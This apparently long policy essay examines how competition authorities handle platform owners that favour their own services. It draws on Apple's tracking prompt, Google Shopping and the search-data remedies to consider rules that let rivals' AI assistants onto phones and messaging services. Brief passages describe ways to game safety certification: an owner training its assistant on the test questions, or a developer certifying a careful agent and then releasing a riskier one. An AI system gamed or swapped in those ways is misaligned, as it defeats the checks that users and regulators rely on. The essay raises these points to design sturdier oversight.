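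In August 2026 Apple agreed to remove the symbol and the word "tracking", to make the two prompts more alike and to let publishers combine their request with Apple's. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that the case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. ZAW, one of the associations that had complained, nevertheless announced a "clear finding of an infringement" in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026) and objected that many publishers would still have to show two windows.

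Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* quotes a statement in which Apple called the old prompt clear and effective, "an opinion shared by the German data protection authorities". Those authorities did view Apple's rule favourably, but they did not think data protection law required it.

The same consent figures can support opposite conclusions. Publishers told the French authority that 65% to 83% of users agreed in the publishers' own windows, but only 35% to 47% agreed in Apple's. Publishers see the difference as lost income, while a privacy campaigner could see it as the result of people finally getting a plain question. Publishers design their own windows and want users to say yes, so the higher rates are not a neutral baseline.

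Even fewer users agreed to Apple's prompt for its own advertising, about 20% by Apple's estimates. The French authority took this as evidence that people do not object to tracking by outside companies in particular. The low figure is also some evidence against the German authority's view that Apple's wording steered users towards agreeing, although a more alarming prompt might have lowered it further.

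Litigation over Apple's App Tracking Transparency continues. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists Apple's French appeal as undecided after a procedural ruling in April 2026. In September, a former UK competition official filed a $2.7 billion class action against Apple, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026).

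A phone maker could easily treat AI assistants the same way. It could show two alarming requests before letting a rival's assistant read the user's messages, but one friendly request before letting its own assistant do so. The privacy risk would be real in both cases, as it was with tracking. The French and Italian authorities based their decisions on the unequal treatment and a simple alternative that Apple had declined to use.

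### Should the company's motive decide?

A security engineer may propose a rule because she is worried about an attack, and a product manager may approve it because it will hurt a competitor. It isn't very useful to ask which of their motives was the company's.

Intent is still worth considering. People inside a company often know better than a court what a rule will do, so an email predicting that it will eliminate competing assistants is evidence that it may. A large fine for an honest mistake would also seem harsh. But companies train their staff not to write such emails, and a legal test based on them rewards the companies with the most careful lawyers. Users also need protection from a dangerous agent, whatever the rule was meant to do.

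Regulators should therefore decide whether to allow a rule based on its effects. The company's motive can help them set the fine and decide how far to trust its evidence. The French authority came close to this approach when it asked whether Apple's design was necessary and proportionate, and noted separately that Apple had knowingly left out the changes that the CNIL recommended.

Comparing the rule with those of companies that have nothing to gain from it can also help. If a messaging service without an AI assistant adopts the same ban as one that sells an assistant, a pretext is less likely. It is still possible, because smaller platforms often copy the rules of larger ones.

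### Who should have to prove it?

The platform owner has the records, which is a good reason to make it justify its rule, as European law does. For instance, a few pages of traffic and cost figures could largely settle Meta's capacity argument against the WhatsApp assistants, and only Meta has those figures.

Taken literally, though, this burden is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that no narrower rule would work. A critic can always think of another. It would be fairer to require the rival or the authority to name a plausible alternative, and then require the owner to answer with data. The burden should also grow the longer a block lasts. A credible report of an attack is enough to block an agent for a week, but a permanent ban should require test results, including results for the owner's own agent.

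Some doubt will usually remain, and then the cost of each possible mistake matters. Let p be the probability that a rule is genuine, G the harm to users if an authority strikes down a genuine rule, and R the harm to competition if it leaves a pretext in force. Striking the rule down has an expected cost of p × G, and leaving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Striking it down is therefore the better choice when

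p < R / (R + G).

If G is €10 million and R is €4 million, the threshold is about 29%, so the authority should leave the rule alone unless it is at least 71% sure that the rule is a pretext. If the market might tip permanently towards the owner, R could be €30 million. The threshold would then rise to 75%, and the authority should strike down even a rule that is probably genuine if it is less than 75% sure of that.

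Nobody will know precisely how much harm comes from admitting dangerous agents or from excluding good ones. The press will report it when a platform admits a dangerous agent, but the platform may never learn that a company closed because its good agent was excluded. Even an honest safety team will therefore tend to be too strict. An authority that looks mainly at complaints from rivals may instead favor admitting too many agents.

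Authorities can limit the harm from a mistake by changing a rule instead of abolishing it, as the Bundeskartellamt did with Apple's prompt, but the changed rule may protect users less. In the commentary *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* ("Cartel Office Obliges Apple to Use Manipulative Design"), Reuter (2026) argues that Apple's warning protected people quite well and that the new version weakens it at their expense. The authority says that it wants users to choose freely and does not mind how many refuse. Apple has until about mid-December 2026 to introduce the new prompt in Germany, so there are no figures yet on whether people who would rather not be tracked will still manage to refuse.

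## Which remedies work?

An authority that finds a platform's rule unlawful has to decide what the company must do about it. If the authority only imposes a fine, the company chooses the replacement rule. A detailed order gives the authority more control, but its officials have to understand the platform well enough to check that the company obeys.

| Remedy | What the company must do | What the regulator must do | Tested example | Record |
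|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pay and stop the conduct | Prove the breach and win the appeals | Google's Android contracts | Final after eight years |
| Equal-treatment order | Give rivals the terms it gives itself | Keep measuring how it treats them | Google Shopping | Rivals got places on the page but, they say, few visitors |
| Access duty with a regulated price | Supply a connection or data | Set the price and technical terms | Google's search data in the EU | One customer on Google's own terms; new terms start in 2027 |
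| Interim order | Restore the earlier terms | Show a likely breach and urgent harm | WhatsApp | Rivals regained access; appeal pending |
| Independent certification | Accept an outsider's decision | Supervise the certifiers | Medical implants in the EU | Missed a serious fraud |
| Internal separation | Keep two teams' money and decisions apart | Inspect the inside of the company | BT's telephone network | Helped rivals, but needed strengthening |
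| Ban on holding both roles | Sell or close one business | Define where one business ends | India's online marketplaces | Companies restructured around it |

### Are fines enough?

The European Commission fined Google over its Android contracts in 2018, but the fine, about €4.1 billion, became final only on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). A fine that takes this long would not help an AI start-up that lost its users in the first year.

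Fines can also be too small to deter. Rijo reports that the €460 million fine over Google Search in July 2026 was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, and that the breach had lasted 28 months. The fine was therefore about €16.4 million for each month of the breach. If favouring its own services earned Google more than that, it still profited after paying the fine. But the threat of enforcement can change conduct, as it probably did when Amazon lowered its own brands in its rankings in October 2023.

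### Did equal treatment bring Google's rivals back?

The longest test of an equal-treatment order began with the *Google Shopping* decision of 2017. The European Commission ordered Google to treat rival price-comparison services as it treated its own, but did not specify a detailed method. The law firm Shearman & Sterling found this surprising because Google had offered the Commission several sets of commitments during the investigation.

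Google chose an auction in which comparison services could bid for places in the box of pictures at the top of the results. Google Shopping would bid too, operating "as if it were a separate business", a spokesman told Fortune (2017). Suppose a shop pays a comparison service €0.50 for each click and the service needs €0.10 to cover its costs, so it can bid up to €0.40. Google Shopping can make the same bid, but its payment stays inside Google, while a rival that wins pays most of its income to a competitor.

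A year later, a group of comparison services wrote to the Commission that the harm "has continued unabated", according to Fortune (2018). ITPro's *Price comparison rivals blast Google's “illegal conduct” in ongoing antitrust furore* reports that they also accused Google of filling the auction with fake comparison services and encouraging advertising agencies to pose as real ones.

The European order changed Google's search results page. Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, searched from France, Germany, the UK and the US for popular brands of 12 household products. In Europe, rivals held 51% of the places in the boxes of shopping advertisements they shared with Google. They held none in the US, where the order does not apply.

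However, a rival can appear on the page without gaining a visitor, because a click on one of these pictures normally takes the buyer straight to the shop. In 2020 the law firm Hausfeld published *Google's (Non-) Compliance*, a study based on data from 25 comparison services. Hyman and colleagues cite a study from that year which claimed that less than 1% of the traffic through Google Shopping went to rival services. The comparison services wanted a tougher order, so they are not neutral sources. But both findings could be true if rivals became middlemen for advertisements without regaining visitors who compare prices on their sites.

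Hyman and colleagues also ran an online simulation to see what makes people click. About 23% clicked on a box of pictures labelled Google Shopping, and 21% clicked when the label named an invented company, Netcompare. Plain links to Google and its rivals each attracted less than 4%. When Google and the comparison site Kelkoo each had half of the box, Kelkoo received 44% of the clicks when it was on the right and 65% when it was on the left. Pictures and position mattered much more than the company's name. The study is an unfinished draft, and FairSearch, a lobby group for Google's rivals, paid for part of the work, but Hyman and colleagues describe the remedy's likely effect on clicks as only modest.

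In 2017 the technology industry blog Project DISCO answered the complaint about traffic by arguing that Google could not give back visitors whom comparison sites had lost for other reasons. Redesigning Google's shopping box, for example, will not bring back shoppers who now start on Amazon. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that its remedy had ended the abuse (Janes, 2026, *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*). The Commission had hired the auditor KPMG and the marketing firm Mavens to help it monitor the remedy, Firstpost reported, but their help did not settle what counted as success.

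The same argument has returned under the DMA. Google's September 2026 redesign was supposed to make other comparison services more visible. *Google Shopping Dominating The European Product Search Results Post DMA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports data from the marketing company BrightEdge showing that Google Shopping appears in the new comparison box 16 to 35 times as often as the next service in Spain, Italy, France and Germany. Google Shopping may simply have more relevant offers, but a gap this large needs explaining.

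Several industry groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that Google's solution could favour intermediaries over companies that sell directly to customers. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* that the redesign includes separate units for these companies. Those units still leave less space on the page for others.

An equal-treatment order for AI tools should specify what the authority will measure. For an app store, this could be the average time to approve an update. For a phone, it could be how many taps it takes to open each assistant and how often each completes the same task.

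### The American search remedies and AI

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and he chose the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

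The ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini, although the case was about search. Mehta wanted to stop Google from protecting its AI products with the kind of contracts that had protected its search engine. A phone maker can now install ChatGPT beside Gemini without breaking an exclusive deal with Google. But the ban does not require Google to let ChatGPT use the same phone functions as Gemini, so it would do little about a security rule that kept ChatGPT from using them.

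Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the deals are not exclusive. The US government has asked an appeals court to reverse this (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is appealing against the monopoly ruling itself.

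Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google says the enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The two sides are still arguing about what the order requires, so it is too early to say whether it has helped any AI company.

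### What should access cost?

The WhatsApp dispute showed that free access can subsidise large rivals and that a high fee can shut rivals out again. An authority can set a fee between these extremes in several ways.

Suppose a messaging service spends €0.60 a month carrying an outside assistant's replies to one user. The assistant earns €2 a month from that user and spends €0.90 on its AI model, so it can afford a fee of up to €1.10. The service's own assistant also earns €2 a month per user but spends only €0.80 on its model, leaving a profit of €0.60 after the same €0.60 carrying cost.

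| Way of setting the fee | Monthly fee | Left for the outside assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | €0 | €1.10 | The owner subsidises large rivals |
| Cost plus a 10% return | €0.66 | €0.44 | The owner can exaggerate its costs |
| Cost plus the owner's lost profit | €1.20 | −€0.10 | It protects the owner's existing profit |
| 15% of the assistant's revenue | €0.30 | €0.80 | It ignores how much traffic the assistant causes |
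| The price of a similar service elsewhere | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | A similar service may not exist |

Economists call the third method the efficient component pricing rule. It admits only rivals that are at least as efficient as the owner, which prevents waste. But the outside assistant in the example fails by ten cents, and a new company can rarely match an established one's costs in its first year. The rule also preserves any profit the owner makes from its dominance.

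The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms. Google first offered a full set of European data for between €1.6 million and €9.9 million a quarter, according to PPC Land. Google's privacy filter removed 90% to 100% of the distinct searches, including the rare ones that small search engines most needed. Only one company took a licence, for a small sample of the data.

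Google wanted a price based on what the data were worth to buyers. Its internal estimates on this basis ran as high as $20 billion to $25 billion in total. In July 2026 the European Commission based the price on cost instead. According to the Commission, from January 2027 Google may charge for preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its average cost of capital. Providers of AI chatbots that search the web can buy the data to improve their search functions, but not to train general-purpose models.

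The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) objected to the draft of this formula because it left Google's main investments out of the costs. The objection has some merit, since collecting good search data requires running a good search engine. But Google already earns money from that search engine, and the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Google Search Data Sharing under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) expects sharing to help competitors offer more relevant results at lower cost.

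The Commission also partly addressed the subsidy problem by letting Google charge an extra margin to recipients large enough to qualify as gatekeepers, but never to small or medium-sized companies. However, all recipients share the common running costs equally. If these costs came to €6 million a year and six companies took the data, each would pay €1 million. That is €20 a user for a search engine with 50,000 users, the minimum for access, and two cents a user for one with 50 million.

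A messaging service could charge for traffic instead, with a free allowance for small developers. In the example, letting each developer have 100,000 users for free would cost the service at most €60,000 a month per developer. A large AI company might split itself into several developers to claim several allowances, so the authority would have to count companies with the same owner as one developer.

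Any cost-based fee also requires someone to check the owner's accounts, because an owner can make access look expensive by charging its rivals for engineers who would have worked on the system anyway. The European Commission sometimes judges a fee afterwards instead. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that €430 million of the total was for Google Play, partly because Google's fees for sending customers to offers elsewhere were too high and lasted too long. Judging fees afterwards is less work for officials, but in the meantime developers don't know whether a fee is allowed.

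### Can a company police its own conflict of interest?

A platform owner could separate the safety team that approves outside AI tools from the product team that sells the company's own. The safety team would have its own budget, and its bonuses would not depend on sales of the company's assistant. It would also keep rivals' test files from the product team.

Internal separation has had a long test in British telecoms. In 2006 BT, the former telephone monopoly, moved its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to serve rival broadband companies on the same terms as BT's own broadband business. Rivals connected millions of lines within a few years, although lower access prices also helped. The regulator later decided that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's investments, and in 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company.

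A safety team would be harder to separate than a network of cables. One reason is that the team needs to know about new attacks, which the engineers who build the company's own assistant often discover first. Another is that an executive can influence the team without giving an order, for example by cutting the budget for reviewing rivals' tools. The regulator would have to examine budgets and messages as well as the organisation chart.

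In online advertising, Google runs a leading tool that websites use to sell space, the exchange that auctions it and tools that advertisers use to bid. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own exchange. Among other things, Google's tool for websites gave the exchange advance information about the rival bid it had to beat. The Commission ordered Google to end its conflicts of interest and let it first propose how, but took the preliminary view that Google would have to sell part of the business.

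In a similar case, a US judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but refused to break up the company, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a sale by early December 2026 either.

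### What happens when the law bans the dual role?

The US broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, separating its long-distance business from the local networks on which all long-distance companies depended. The local companies no longer had a long-distance business to favour. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than half by 1996. But for most of that time the local companies could not offer long-distance calls, so customers missed out on some competition.

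India's experience with online shopping was less encouraging. Since February 2019, India has barred marketplaces with foreign owners from controlling the goods on their sites, and barred companies in which those marketplaces hold shares from selling there. Amazon cut its stake in the parent company of Cloudtail, one of its biggest sellers in India, from 49% to 24%, and Cloudtail went back to selling on Amazon. In 2021 Reuters reported from internal documents that about 35 of Amazon's more than 400,000 Indian sellers had accounted for around two-thirds of its online sales in early 2019. Amazon said it complied with the law.

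A ban on the dual role would be even harder to define in AI, because a search engine that summarises a page or a phone that corrects spelling may already use the same kind of model as an assistant. Users would also lose any of the affected products they like, as happened in the Amazon experiments when researchers hid Amazon's brands.

A ban also would not remove every reason to exclude outside AI tools. An owner that had sold its AI business would no longer want to promote it, but would still want to protect the platform.

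### How can a safety rule survive the remedy?

An authority can open a platform to rivals and still let the owner keep out dangerous tools. The owner then needs a rule for deciding which tools to exclude, and outsiders must be able to review that rule.

| Part of the rule | What it costs | How an owner could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Attackers can read them too | Write criteria that only its own tool can meet |
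| The same test for the owner's tool | Engineers' time and perhaps embarrassing results | Train its tool on the test questions |
| Reasons for each refusal | Staff time and some risk of revealing an attack | Send everyone the same vague paragraph |
| Time limits | More reviewers or more hurried decisions | Ask for more information on the last day |
| Emergency suspension with quick outside review | Reviewers on call and some mistaken suspensions | Keep finding new reasons to suspend the same tool |
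| Logs open to audit | Storage, security and auditors' fees | Record decisions but not the discussions behind them |

An outside laboratory can make most of these tricks harder. If it keeps half the test questions secret, the owner cannot train its assistant on them. The laboratory can also compare the owner's tool with a rival's in blind tests. The owner could publish the types of attack a tool must resist, but give the working details only to the laboratory and the affected developer.

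Outside certifiers also have weaknesses. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. PIP hid the silicone when inspectors visited. An AI developer could likewise submit a careful version of its agent for testing and release a riskier one afterwards. Certifiers therefore need to make surprise checks on the version people use. A certifier paid by applicants may also be reluctant to fail a good customer, so the authority could assign certifiers instead of letting developers choose.

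Google's Android scheme lets Google set the standards for rival assistants. Under the Commission's search-data order, an independent auditor has to check a company's security before it receives any data and then every year. The audits are slower than letting Google decide, but Google cannot reject a company merely because it distrusts the company's security.

In an emergency, the platform owner could block a tool at once and send its evidence to the tool's developer and an outside reviewer within a day. The reviewer would have a week to decide, and the block would end unless the reviewer extended it. If a mistaken suspension costs the developer €20,000 a day, a one-week review would limit the loss to €140,000, compared with €1.2 million for a 60-day investigation. The reviewer must be able to extend the block when a serious danger remains plausible, or attackers could wait for it to expire.

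The search-data dispute shows why an authority needs firm deadlines. According to PPC Land, the Commission asked Google in March 2025 for a week of Irish search data to test the privacy filter. It gained effective access more than three months later and then found inconsistencies. Google also contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation. At least 18 of those who responded had recent links to Google, such as funding or membership, and Google paid several respondents for taking part. An authority that consults on safety criteria should ask respondents to disclose who is paying them.

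### The case against intervention

Google argued that sharing search data would endanger privacy. It told journalists that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches back to named people under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission replied that Google's testing had lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers. It also said that Google had chosen the worst examples and tested the data without the security controls that recipients must use.

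Some of the criticism was still useful. Google found that the Commission's test report gave a success rate of 20% for linking very similar searches in one test, when the correct figure was about 50%. After the consultation, the Commission also raised one privacy threshold from 50 to 1,000. A company can exaggerate a risk out of self-interest and still be right that the risk exists, so an authority should test its claims instead of dismissing them.

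European users sometimes wait longer for new products. Meta's social network Threads and Apple's first AI features for the iPhone both arrived in the EU about five months after their American launch. Apple blamed the DMA for its delay. Users lose those months whether the law requires the delay or the company chooses it to put pressure on lawmakers, and it is difficult to know how much each contributes.

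A remedy can also make a product worse. Google says earlier DMA changes reduced free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and that many users disliked its September redesign in tests. The Next Web points out that Google has not published the data behind either claim. Hotels and airlines could check the first claim against their own booking records. To check the second, the Commission could ask an outside researcher to show the old and new layouts to randomly chosen users, as the Amazon experiments did.

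The objection that companies will stop opening their platforms is the hardest to test, because a messaging service that never lets in outside assistants leaves no rejected developer to complain and no lost users to count. Nobody appears to have measured whether the *Android Auto* judgment has had this effect. Besides allowing a fee, authorities could reduce the risk by letting an owner announce a limited trial with a fixed end date. They would have to limit how often a company could repeat such trials, since it might use a series of them to avoid giving developers secure access.
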